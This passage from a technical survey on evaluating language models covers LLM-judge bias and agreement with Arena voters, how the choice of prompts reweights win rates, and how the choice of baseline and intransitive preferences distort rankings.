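Flash-Lite, a Google model, showed the largest preference for its own company's models. But Anthropic's Haiku favoured Google's models almost as much, so being made by the same company probably doesn't explain most of this preference. Human voters had also ranked one of Google's models first and all three of Anthropic's last. A judge with the same preferences as the voters but less random variation would exaggerate those leads, and the exaggeration would appear in the table as bias. Opus and Sonnet are more likely to show real self-preference, because they ranked the older Claude Opus 4 fourth out of nine, while voters ranked it seventh.

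*Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that LLM judges also favour models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. This can distort comparisons of training methods, because many researchers use an LLM to write training examples. Suppose method A trains a model on examples written by GPT-4, and method B trains one on examples written by people. If GPT-4 is the judge, the first model may win partly because its responses sound like GPT-4's. Checking that the judge is not one of the models being compared would not reveal this bias.

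### Five judges on the same 4,000 comparisons

Researchers without human labels often check a result by repeating the evaluation with a judge from another company. Han and Kim studied how much evidence that check provides. They preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the verdicts.

The comparisons came from Arena votes cast between April and July 2025. Han and Kim kept single-turn conversations in which the voter had chosen a winner, and selected nine models that formed 33 pairs with at least 111 comparisons each. After they set some comparisons aside to check their software, 4,000 were left. Each judge saw each comparison in both orders, and Han and Kim recorded a tie if the judge picked different winners.

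They measured agreement with the voters in two ways. Cohen's kappa covers individual verdicts and is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kendall's tau covers the ranking of the nine models. It is the share of model pairs that the judge and the voters put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Nine models make 36 pairs, so the tau values convert directly into numbers of reversed pairs:

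| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 of 36 |

Han and Kim predicted a median kappa below 0.6 and a median tau above 0.8, in line with the common view that judges can be unreliable on single comparisons but still rank models well. The median kappa was 0.22, as predicted, but the median tau was only 0.67. Kappa makes the judges look somewhat worse than they were, because the analysis excluded voters' ties but counted every judge's tie as a disagreement. The published figures imply that, when the judges picked a winner, Sonnet agreed with the voter about 64% of the time, Flash-Lite about 70% and Luna about 54%.

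#### What a second judge added

Voters had a statistically significant favourite in 23 of the 33 model pairs. Han and Kim counted how often each judge also reached a significant result, and how often it was the same as the voters'. For this test they used the three cheapest judges, one from each company:

| Judge or judges | Significant results | Same as the voters' |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
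| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

On average, 80% of a single judge's results matched the voters', compared with 90% of the results that two judges agreed on. The whole gain came from removing Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite each made only one mistake, and it was the same one, so requiring them to agree changed nothing. Requiring Luna to agree with either of them left a result for only eight of the 23 pairs.

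A second judge can thus expose a bad one only when the two disagree. If they agree, a researcher cannot tell whether both are good or whether they share a bias. A majority vote among all five judges did not solve the problem, because it produced a less accurate ranking (tau 0.78) than Haiku or Flash-Lite did alone.

More verdicts from the same judge helped little. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 comparisons for each pair of models and checked how reliably each sample picked the voters' favourite. With Haiku and Flash-Lite as judges, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of 23 pairs, while people often needed more. But even samples of 100 did not reliably pick the favourite on six pairs with Sonnet, eight with Opus and 16 with Luna. As the earlier formula implies, extra data cannot remove the bonus that a biased judge gives to one side.

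#### How far the result goes

Each comparison had a single vote from one user. Where all three cheap judges picked a winner, they all disagreed with that vote on 15.8% of comparisons. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. Shared bias would produce this pattern, but so would careless or unusual votes, because every competent judge would disagree with them. Han and Kim found some support for the second explanation. Odd votes average out over all the comparisons between two models, and at that level all three judges got the result wrong for only one pair of models.

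The results also depend heavily on Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off. Leaving it out raises the median tau to 0.78, still just below the threshold Han and Kim had set. They could not tell whether the setting or the model caused Luna's poor results. They had also planned to include a sixth judge but dropped it for practical reasons after seeing some of the results.

The study measures agreement with Arena's voters, not correctness. The two most capable judges agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku did, perhaps because they gave more weight to accuracy and less to presentation. Han and Kim mention this possibility but do not test it. If it is right, the judge with the highest tau is the best substitute for Arena's voters but may not be the best measure of alignment.

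### Whether poor verdicts can produce good rankings

Han and Kim cite some evidence for the view they set out to test. In a 2025 study, Gera and colleagues compared 48 versions of LLM judges by how well their rankings matched a human leaderboard. They found that a judge's accuracy on individual comparisons did not reliably predict the quality of its ranking.

The formula explains how this can happen. Suppose a judge is right only 65% of the time, but equally often for every model. A true win rate of 60% then appears as 53%, and one of 70% as 56%. The leads are much smaller, but with enough prompts the order is still correct. However, a judge with 85% accuracy can get the order wrong if its errors all favour one side. Han and Kim report that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved that bias can disturb rankings even when accuracy is high.

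The size of the difference between the models also matters. GPT-4.1 ranked the six models in Lee and colleagues' Arena test correctly in most splits, but even the closest two were almost six points apart in win rate, and the furthest were 64 points apart. A paper about a new training method usually compares two versions of the same model, where a small bias in the judge may be larger than the true difference.

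Dorner and colleagues also proved that if an LLM judge is no more accurate than the models it evaluates, using it with bias correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed. An evaluation that would take 1,000 human verdicts without the LLM would still take at least 500 with it. The limit applies most clearly to the newest models, for which no better judge exists. A strong judge of much weaker models may save more labels.

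### Human judges

These calculations all treat human verdicts as the truth, but people also disagree with each other. Chiang and colleagues call human preferences noisy, and the labellers who evaluated InstructGPT agreed only about 73% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and each labeller found it independently with probability c, two labellers would agree with probability c² + (1 − c)². Agreement of 73% implies that c is about 84%. With one such labeller per comparison, a true win rate of 60% would appear as 57%.

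Human error also makes LLM judges look less accurate than they are. When Sonnet picked a winner in Han and Kim's data, it agreed with the human vote about 64% of the time. If Arena's voters are right 84% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to Sonnet's, Sonnet must be right about 71% of the time. If the voters are right only 70% of the time, that figure rises to about 85%. One vote per comparison is not enough to distinguish these two cases.

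Expertise affects which mistakes people make. Someone without legal training can tell which of two explanations of a contract is easier to read, but may not know which is correct. If A writes more fluently and B is more often right, such a judge will have a high a and a low b, just like an LLM that favours polished prose. Time pressure probably has a similar effect, because headings and tone are visible at a glance while an error in the middle of a long answer is not. Arena accepts votes from anyone, with no minimum reading time that would prevent this, whereas the GDPval benchmark used professionals from the relevant occupation. Win rates from these two groups measure different things, even if both count as human preference. (The section on whether the preferred model is better aligned covers factual errors that voters miss.)

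Some disagreement between judges reflects different tastes rather than error. If 60% of users want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one, the concise model's true win rate is 60%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the target may have to be the full spread of human judgments instead of a single correct label. Taking a majority vote among several judges corrects mistakes when there is a right answer, but when tastes differ it shrinks the minority's share of the result. With one randomly chosen user per comparison, the concise model wins 60% of the time. With a majority vote among three users it wins 65%, and with a very large panel it wins almost every time.

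## How the choice of prompts changes the win rate

Even a perfect judge can only compare responses to the prompts that researchers choose. If each model handles some kinds of request better than the other, the choice of prompts can decide which one wins.

### The win rate as a weighted average

Suppose that researchers sort their prompts into kinds. Let w be the share of prompts that belong to a kind, and p A's win rate on that kind. Then:

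win rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The weights add up to 100%. Here is A's win rate against B on two sets of prompts:

| Kind of prompt | A's win rate | Share of first set | Share of second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Coding | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Requests that call for refusal or caution | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| **A's overall win rate** | | **54%** | **42%** |

A wins on the first set and B wins on the second, although neither model has changed. Each percentage point of chat prompts adds 0.1 points to A's lead, and each percentage point of prompts that call for caution subtracts 0.3 points. A therefore leads only if the set has more than three times as many chat prompts as prompts that call for caution.

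"A is better overall" has no definite meaning until someone states how much weight each kind of prompt gets, unless A wins more than half of its comparisons on every kind. In that case, A leads under any weighting.

Adding prompts in the same proportions would not remove the difference between the two mixes. With 50,000 prompts, the margin of error would shrink to about 0.4 points, but the win rate would still be close to 54% for the first mix and 42% for the second.

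The kinds of prompts can be as narrow as single prompts. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes the average over a distribution of prompts, such as one user's chat history or a company's customer requests. On a benchmark, the distribution is the designers' list of prompts, each weighted equally.

### What AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard contain

AlpacaEval's 805 prompts come from five public collections, as Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *AlpacaFarm*:

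| Source | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 252 | 31% |
| Open Assistant | 188 | 23% |
| Koala | 156 | 19% |
| Anthropic's "helpful" test set | 129 | 16% |
| Vicuna | 80 | 10% |

Typical prompts are questions about the causes of the Great Depression or requests for toys that encourage imaginative play. They imitate real requests to the Alpaca demo, which the designers could not publish for privacy reasons. To check the imitation, the designers also evaluated 11 systems on 200 of the real requests, and the two sets of win rates matched closely (r² = 0.97).

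That is good evidence for simple requests, with two limits. The systems' win rates ranged from about 11% to 79%, a spread so wide that almost any reasonable set of prompts would rank them in a similar order. The researchers also removed toxic and unsafe questions from the 200 requests, so the check does not cover the prompts on which A does worst in the example above.

In the *AlpacaEval* documentation, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the prompts may not represent advanced use and that the benchmark does not measure harm. They advise against using it to decide whether to release a model. They found that the Self-Instruct prompts were the least useful for telling models apart, and suggested that one could drop them. Dropping them would raise the Koala prompts' share of the benchmark from 19% to 28%. Choosing prompts to separate models is different from choosing them to represent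 users, and Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that it can tempt people to pick data that supports their hypothesis.

Arena-Hard's prompts deliberately differ from those of ordinary use. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) lists seven qualities that count toward a prompt's selection: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. None of them concerns whether a request is dangerous. Each topic supplies two prompts, so a common topic has the same weight in the win rate as a rare one.

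Li and colleagues nevertheless report 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings, which suggests that the unusual weighting rarely changed the order of the models they tested. This agreement is weaker evidence that the weighting would preserve the order of two versions of the same model that differ mainly in how they handle one kind of request.

### How much reweighting changes rankings

In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) studied four benchmarks that score answers for accuracy or overlap with a reference text. They found that models tended to succeed and fail on the same groups of prompts, sometimes because the prompts needed a shared skill such as arithmetic. A benchmark with many such prompts gives that skill a large weight, whether or not the designers intended it.

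The researchers then drew 100,000 random sets of weights for the individual prompts. On three of the benchmarks, a model's score could change by up to 10%. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, the top two models swapped places in about half of the weightings. On a news summarization benchmark, there were almost no reversals.

The ANLI result is weaker evidence about the choice of prompts than it seems. Drawing random weights for 1,200 separate prompts is the Bayesian bootstrap, a standard way to estimate sampling error. It seldom gives a whole kind of prompt more weight, because a high weight on one arithmetic question tends to offset a low weight on another. If two models swap places in half of the draws, that mostly means they were tied.

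Ailem and colleagues also grouped prompts by which models got them right. They then scored the models on one representative prompt from each group, or weighted each prompt by its distance from its group's representative. Some models moved five places in the ranking. These methods are closer to a real change in the mix of prompts, although keeping only the representatives also makes the test smaller and noisier.

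Other researchers have reweighted whole tasks, sources or skills. They too measured accuracy or similar scores instead of win rates, but win rates are averaged in the same way. *BenchScope* (2026) gave random weights to six benchmarks. The leading model lost first place in 38% of the trials, and 23 models came first at least once. With weights closer to equal, the leader still changed in 19% of trials. The ranking covered well over a thousand models, so the race for first place was unusually close.

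*Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026), which compares search methods that find suitable tools for AI agents, contains a real case of the reversal in the worked example. One kind of task supplied 774 of the 1,235 queries. One method led when this kind of task had at least half the weight, and another led when it had none, though neither method's predictions changed.

Rankings can also be fairly stable. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases. Leaving out one source of cases moved some models by up to five places and some scores by up to 13.5 percentage points, but the best and worst models stayed the same. *StoreBench* (2026), which has AI agents run an online shop, reports results under three weightings of business performance, reliability and continuity. The top four models and the last one kept their places, and only two models in the middle swapped. Changing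 the weights is unlikely to displace a model that leads on nearly everything, but it can more easily change the order of two training methods that trade one ability against another.

### Rankings for particular prompts

Arena receives too few prompts of most kinds to rank models separately on each. Frick and colleagues give the example of prompts about SQL, a database language, which make up only 0.6% of the total. A stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so collecting enough votes on SQL prompts would take around a million votes overall.

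"Prompt-to-Leaderboard" trains a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. The model reads a prompt and predicts a Bradley-Terry score for each of 130 models on that prompt. For example, it predicts that OpenAI's o1-mini would beat GPT-4o on arithmetic but lose to it on suspenseful horror stories.

On 41,507 votes held out of training, these predictions were much better than those of a single overall ranking. They improved on the overall ranking by several times as much as the overall ranking improved on a coin toss. Arena tends to pair models of similar strength, so an overall ranking gives little indication of which will win, and the prompt matters more than it would between very unequal models.

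Frick and colleagues also used the predictions to send each prompt to the model most likely to win it. All four versions of this system that they entered on Arena scored higher than the best single model available to them. The best version led by 25 Elo points, or a win rate of about 54%. Switching between models could only have helped if different models were best for different prompts.

#### Expert and general prompts

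In November 2025 Arena launched a ranking based on only the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* (2025), published that December, compares it with the ranking for general prompts. Here are the results for two models, with win rates calculated from the scores:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok 4.1 | Implied win rate for Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prompts | 1460 | 1465 | 49% |
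| Expert prompts | 1545 | 1440 | 65% |

A five-point gap could be noise, so the safest reading is a tie on general prompts and a clear lead for Opus on expert ones. If the scores are accurate, Opus would tie overall in a mixture with only about 5% expert prompts.

Models that reason at length before answering tended to do better on expert prompts, but there were exceptions. Opus, for example, gained 85 points on these prompts without extended reasoning and only about 52 with it. Such gains are meaningful only relative to other models' gains, because a Bradley-Terry ranking determines only the differences between scores, not their overall level.

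#### Languages

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They found that rankings differed much more between languages than between tasks. Grok-4 was among the top five overall but came last for Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

Moondra and colleagues also calculated that 72% of the votes cancel out, meaning that each can be matched with an opposite vote on the same two models. They attribute this to groups of users with conflicting preferences. But if the votes on every pair of models split 64 to 36 at random, 72% would cancel without any such groups.

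Small groups are another problem. The researchers fitted rankings to groups with as few as 50 votes, fewer than the number of models, and measured each ranking's accuracy on the same votes. This makes small groups seem to have strong and distinctive preferences, and language groups are often small, while task groups are large. Random groups of votes produced much less distinctive rankings, which is evidence against group size as the explanation if those groups were equally small. Language probably does matter, since models differ in how well they know each language, but Grok-4's last place may be partly due to chance.

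*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) shows how to take this uncertainty into account. Its method lets each model's strength vary with features of the prompt and calculates a range of plausible ranks instead of a single rank. On about 55,000 older Arena votes, the estimated order of five models changed as prompts got longer. The plausible ranges also widened, and beyond a certain length the data were insufficient to rank several of the models against each other. A ranking for one kind of prompt is more relevant to people who send such prompts, but it is usually based on less evidence.

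### Why rare failures barely register

On a benchmark with 500 prompts, one harmful response can lower a model's win rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, and only if it turns a win into a loss.

Nor is a clean record strong evidence of safety. If a model fails on a fraction f of requests, the chance that it will not fail on any of 805 prompts is:

(1 − f)⁸⁰⁵

A model that fails on 0.37% of prompts has a 5% chance of showing no failures in a random sample of 805. A model with no failures in such a sample could therefore still fail roughly 3,700 times a day if it handles a million requests daily.

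Now suppose that 1% of ordinary requests are dangerous, and that A gives a harmful answer to a fifth of those. B never does, judges always prefer the safe answer, and the two models are otherwise equal. The best way to find the difference is to change the prompts:

| | Prompts from ordinary use | Dangerous requests only |
|---|---|---|
| A's expected failures on 805 prompts | 1.6 | 161 |
| Chance that A has no failures on 805 prompts | 20% | practically zero |
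| A's win rate against B | 49.9% | 40% |
| Prompts needed to detect B's lead (80% power) | about 2 million | about 200 |

With 805 ordinary prompts, sampling error can hide A's failures, though a larger sample would eventually reveal them. But even a perfectly measured win rate would be 49.9%, which most readers would take for a tie. The gap from 50% is small because dangerous requests have little weight in the average, and adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't change that weight.

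A win rate ignores the size of a loss, so it cannot penalize a severe failure more than a narrow one. A harmonic mean can, because it gives the most weight to the lowest scores. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines a benchmark of 498 programming tasks that uses a harmonic mean. One near-total failure carried 33.6% of the weight in a model's score, compared with 0.2% in a plain average. This makes the score depend on very few tasks, but the paper describes penalizing such failures as a reasonable choice.

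Large samples of real use help to some extent. In October 2026 Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions, looking for failures such as deleting files without permission. That is about 3,300 sessions per model, so finding no failures for a model would rule out a failure rate above roughly 0.1%. The section on whether the preferred model is the better aligned one covers tests that look for such behaviour directly.

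### Whether real use provides the right weights

Researchers can avoid arbitrary weights by drawing prompts at random from real use, so that each kind of request counts in proportion to how often people make it. Zhang and Ranganath's argument for the win rate also assumes that prompts are drawn this way. The win rate then supports the claim that, on a typical request from these users, judges are more likely to prefer A's response. That may be exactly the right measure for a company choosing a chatbot for the same users.

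A claim based on a win rate applies only to the users in the sample. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, analysed 583,043 opening prompts from its own chat application and found that people in different professions use language models differently. A model that wins among programmers may therefore lose among nurses. Frick and colleagues' method partly solves this problem, because 100 to 250 prompts from a category were enough to approximate the ranking that votes in that category would give. A company could apply the method to its own customers' requests, but the result would predict how Arena's voters would judge the responses, not how those customers would.

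The tasks people give models also change over time. Arena reported in June 2026 that people had given its agents 160,480 tasks in one week. Writing code made up 17.5% of them, research 10.8%, and planning and brainstorming 10.6%. Most of AlpacaEval's short questions from 2023 are very different from these tasks. To reflect current use, Arena gives recent data more weight in its agent rankings, which do not use pairwise votes.

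The most frequent requests are not always the most important, which is a more basic objection and also applies to Zhang and Ranganath's argument. One could weight each kind of prompt by its frequency multiplied by how much a good answer matters. In the worked example with the 70/20/10 mix, B overtakes A if a prompt that calls for caution counts more than 2.3 times as much as a chat prompt. Many people would consider 2.3 far too low for some prompts that call for caution, but the right weight cannot be determined from usage data.

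The past frequency of a request can also be a poor guide to future failures. Once someone discovers a wording that makes a model give dangerous instructions, other people can copy it, and a request that was one in a million may become common within days. A random sample of prompts from the month before would almost certainly not include it.

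## How the choice of opponent changes the result

Papers often compare two training methods through a third model. If method A's model beats a fixed baseline 63% of the time and method C's beats it 60% of the time, readers tend to conclude that A's model is better, although no judge has compared the two directly. That conclusion assumes that results against one opponent carry over to another.

### Hard and soft violations

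The assumption is a form of transitivity. Win rates are transitive if, whenever A beats B in more than half of comparisons and B beats C in more than half, A also beats C in more than half.

A hard violation is a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no ranking can agree with all three results.

In a soft violation, the models can be ranked consistently, but giving each model a single strength score cannot reproduce the sizes of the win rates. For example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that A beats C 69% of the time. An actual win rate of 55% would preserve the ranking but not fit Bradley-Terry.

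Even soft violations can make win rates against a baseline misleading. In the opening example, C could still beat A in 52% of direct comparisons. There would be no cycle, because C beats A and both beat the baseline, but A would rank above C by win rate against the baseline.

### How cycles arise without mistakes

Suppose that the quality of each model's responses varies like the roll of a three-sided die:

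- A's responses score 2, 4 or 9.
- B's responses score 1, 6 or 8.
- C's responses score 3, 5 or 7.

The judge makes no mistakes and always picks the higher score. A's 9 beats all three of B's scores, and its 2 and 4 each beat B's 1, so A wins in 5 of the 9 possible pairings, or 55.6%. B also beats C in 5 of 9, and C beats A in 5 of 9, even though all three models have the same average score of 5.

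Whichever model serves as the baseline, the other two come out in the wrong order:

| Baseline | Win rates against it | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A | C 55.6%, B 44.4% | B beats C |
| B | A 55.6%, C 44.4% | C beats A |
| C | B 55.6%, A 44.4% | A beats B |

Disagreement between people can have the same effect, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the 18th century. Imagine three equally large groups of users with these preferences:

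| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each model therefore beats the next with two-thirds of the votes, although every user ranks the models consistently. The same cycle can arise with a single judge if the groups are three kinds of prompt. It then depends on the mix of prompts, because if one kind made up more than half of them, the model the judge ranked first on that kind would beat both others.

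A single language model may contain a similar mixture. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) has a model choose between the same items many times, and attributes the cycles in its combined choices to competing preferences that are each consistent. If LLM judges behave this way, a cycle in their verdicts may mean that they apply different criteria on different occasions.

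### Cycles in LLM judges' verdicts

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the problem. It used AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and existing responses from 20 models. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged each pair of responses twice in each order. The researchers averaged the four resulting probabilities and counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

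They first examined four sets of three models and counted the prompts on which the three verdicts were inconsistent. Their main count includes inconsistencies that involve ties, such as A beating B and B beating C while A only ties C. They also published a count without the tie band, which leaves almost nothing but true cycles:

| The three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
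|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Best far ahead, others close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Best two close, third far behind | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, inconsistencies were most common when all three models were closely matched, as they usually are when researchers compare training methods. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on more than a fifth of prompts, whichever models were compared. Its verdicts depended so much on the order of the responses that its averages were often near 50%, which counted as ties.

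True cycles were rare for both judges, whereas a judge that chose each winner at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. But GPT-3.5-Turbo's low rate does not make it a good judge. Xu and colleagues suspect that it had other fixed biases, such as a preference for long responses, and a judge that always chose the longest response would never produce a cycle.

Order effects also explain most of GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistencies. When the three models were close, it was inconsistent on 68 prompts, and on 67 of them at least one of its preferences changed when the responses swapped places. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge's reasoning also contributes, but the one remaining prompt is weak evidence for that. Asking the judge to reason step by step made its preferences more stable between orders but increased the number of prompts on which it was inconsistent to 153.

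#### Newer judges

Both of these judges are now several generations old, and more recent results vary. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested six small and medium-sized models, including GPT-5.4-mini, on 200 school reading texts and 200 student essays. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. The rate of true cycles was 0.0% for every judge on both sets of texts.

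Most of the inconsistencies Brocai and Becker found had the form "A ties B, B ties C, but A beats C". These made up between 4% and 29% of all triples. They point out that such verdicts can be correct. Two differences that are each too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one, as in the Rao-Kupper model of ties.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which has judges compare long answers to the same question, reports many more cycles: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. The difference may arise because Brocai and Becker's method turns unstable verdicts into ties, which leaves fewer chances for a cycle. Answers to one question may also be closer in quality than randomly chosen school texts, and cycles are especially common among nearly equal options (*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, 2026).

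### Cycles between whole models

Cycles on single prompts mostly seem to cancel out over a whole benchmark, which makes them matter less. Xu and colleagues compared all 20 models with each other, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and showing it each pair of responses in both orders, and found no cycles between the models' overall win rates. This is the best evidence against alarm about intransitive judges. When the judge saw each pair only once, in a random order, they found one cycle, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

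Human votes also tend to produce a clear winner. In an older set of Arena votes, GPT-4 beat every other model selected for *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), but the results did not satisfy the stronger assumption of a total ordering.

Soft violations remained in Xu and colleagues' data. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. If the three win rates had independent errors, this discrepancy would be about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

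Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models in turn as the baseline, which gave 20 rankings. Only four models had the same rank in all of them, and on average, 61% of models held the same position in any two rankings. This measure is strict, because when two nearly equal models swap places, both count as having moved. Still, a paper that reports that its model ranks one place above a rival might have reported the opposite with another baseline.

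### Baselines that are too strong or too weak

A baseline can also give a poor ranking because it wins or loses too often. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had five newer judges compare every pair among 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version. They then checked how well each model would have worked as the only baseline.

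With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model. The ranking based on it ordered only 5 of the 231 model pairs differently from the ranking based on all comparisons. The worst baseline was o3, the strongest model, with 21 pairs ordered differently. Weak models also made poor baselines.

This is because o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which two models both lose to the baseline doesn't show which of them is better. On average, two models received different verdicts on 45% of prompts when the baseline was o3, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the most informative baseline. Suppose that A does better than C on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts differ. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a one-sided test with 80% power needs 617 such prompts. Getting that many would take about 1,000 prompts with o3 Mini as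 the baseline and almost 1,400 with o3, both more than the benchmark contains.

A larger benchmark would reduce this kind of error but would not remove a true soft violation. On average, baselines approached the accuracy of the full comparison at about 600 prompts, but o3 remained far below it.

The researchers conclude that the choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of judge. Changing the baseline moved the rank correlation with Arena by 0.18 to 0.31, and changing the judge moved it by 0.18. However, they tried 22 baselines and only five judges, and the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of options.

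### Two versions of the same model

Researchers who test a training method usually compare models that have a common origin. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models and found that win rates between such models regularly differ from the rates implied by their results against shared opponents. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive comparisons, but their results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%.

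The explanation goes back to an example from the economist Gérard Debreu. Two recordings of the same piece of music differ in only a few details, so listeners can easily agree on which is better. Choosing between either recording and a different kind of music is more a matter of taste. Two related language models likewise share many strengths, weaknesses and habits of style. These cancel out in a direct comparison, which makes a given difference in quality easier to see, as it is when two models' scores are correlated.

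Bakshi and colleagues measured the effect with a multiplier, k:

log-odds(A beats B) = k × (s_A − s_B)

For unrelated models, k is 1. It was 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other pairs from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57% and one of 70% to 76%. Newer votes gave results in the same direction but were too few for precise estimates.

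If this pattern also holds for training methods, comparing models through a shared baseline will usually understate the better model's lead rather than reverse it. This understatement might explain part of the mismatch in the DPO paper. A multiplier of 1.37 would raise DPO's implied win rate against PPO from 54% to about 56%, closer to the 58% in the direct comparison.

These multipliers exclude ties, which were also more common between related models (44% of votes for two versions of the same model, against 35% for unrelated models). Counting each tie as half a win, as is usual, lowers the multiplier for two versions to 1.19. The effect is modest by that measure, and correcting for it barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

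### Direct comparisons and round-robins

The simplest solution is to compare the two methods' models directly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend this whenever a paper tests a new training method against a similar existing one. A direct comparison doesn't assume transitivity, and it needs fewer judgments. With 805 prompts and each pair judged in one order, it takes 805 judgments, while comparing both models with a baseline takes 1,610. The result applies only to those two models. A high win rate between similar models may also come from one small, consistent difference, so comparisons with other models are still useful for judging how much that difference matters in practice.

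Using several baselines makes a result less dependent on any one of them, but the average then depends on which opponents the researchers include. A round-robin goes further by comparing every model with every other. Xu and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry scores to round-robin results and compared the ranking with Arena's. After correction for length, the number of model pairs in the wrong order fell from 17 to 13 out of 190, a small improvement for ten times as many comparisons. They also propose a tournament that needs fewer comparisons because it matches each new model with opponents of similar strength, and it worked almost as well.

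A round-robin does not remove soft violations, because Bradley-Terry still gives each model a single score. Suppose A beats C 55% of the time and B 60% of the time, while C beats B 75% of the time. A beats both opponents, but its average win rate is 57.5% and C's is 60%, so Bradley-Terry ranks C first. The 55% is more relevant than the ranking to a claim that A's method is better than C's.

The final ranking also hides any cycles. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) point out that rankings are always transitive, whatever the data. They looked for sets of three models in which the first beat the second and the second beat the third. On Arena data, Bradley-Terry scores kept 77% of these sets in order and Elo ratings kept 68%. On a smaller dataset with about 50 votes per pair, Bradley-Terry kept only 57%, though many of the majorities in that dataset may have been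 due to chance.

### Ratings from game theory

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, developed ratings that allow for cycles. They split the log-odds of every result into a transitive part, which ordinary ratings describe, and a cyclic part, which those ratings miss. Multidimensional Elo adds two numbers, u and v, to each player's rating, r:

log-odds(A beats B) = r_A − r_B + u_A·v_B − v_A·u_B

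The test used programs that play the board game Go. Three of them formed a cycle: a version of AlphaGo with a "value network", another with a "policy network", and a rival program called Zen.

| Result | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

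Elo predicts the wrong winner in two of the three matches. The new method's closer fit is unsurprising, since it used 16 extra parameters to describe the 28 pairings among eight programs. Bakshi and colleagues found that similar models barely improved predictions of new Arena votes. Cycles may be too weak in those votes to justify the extra complexity.

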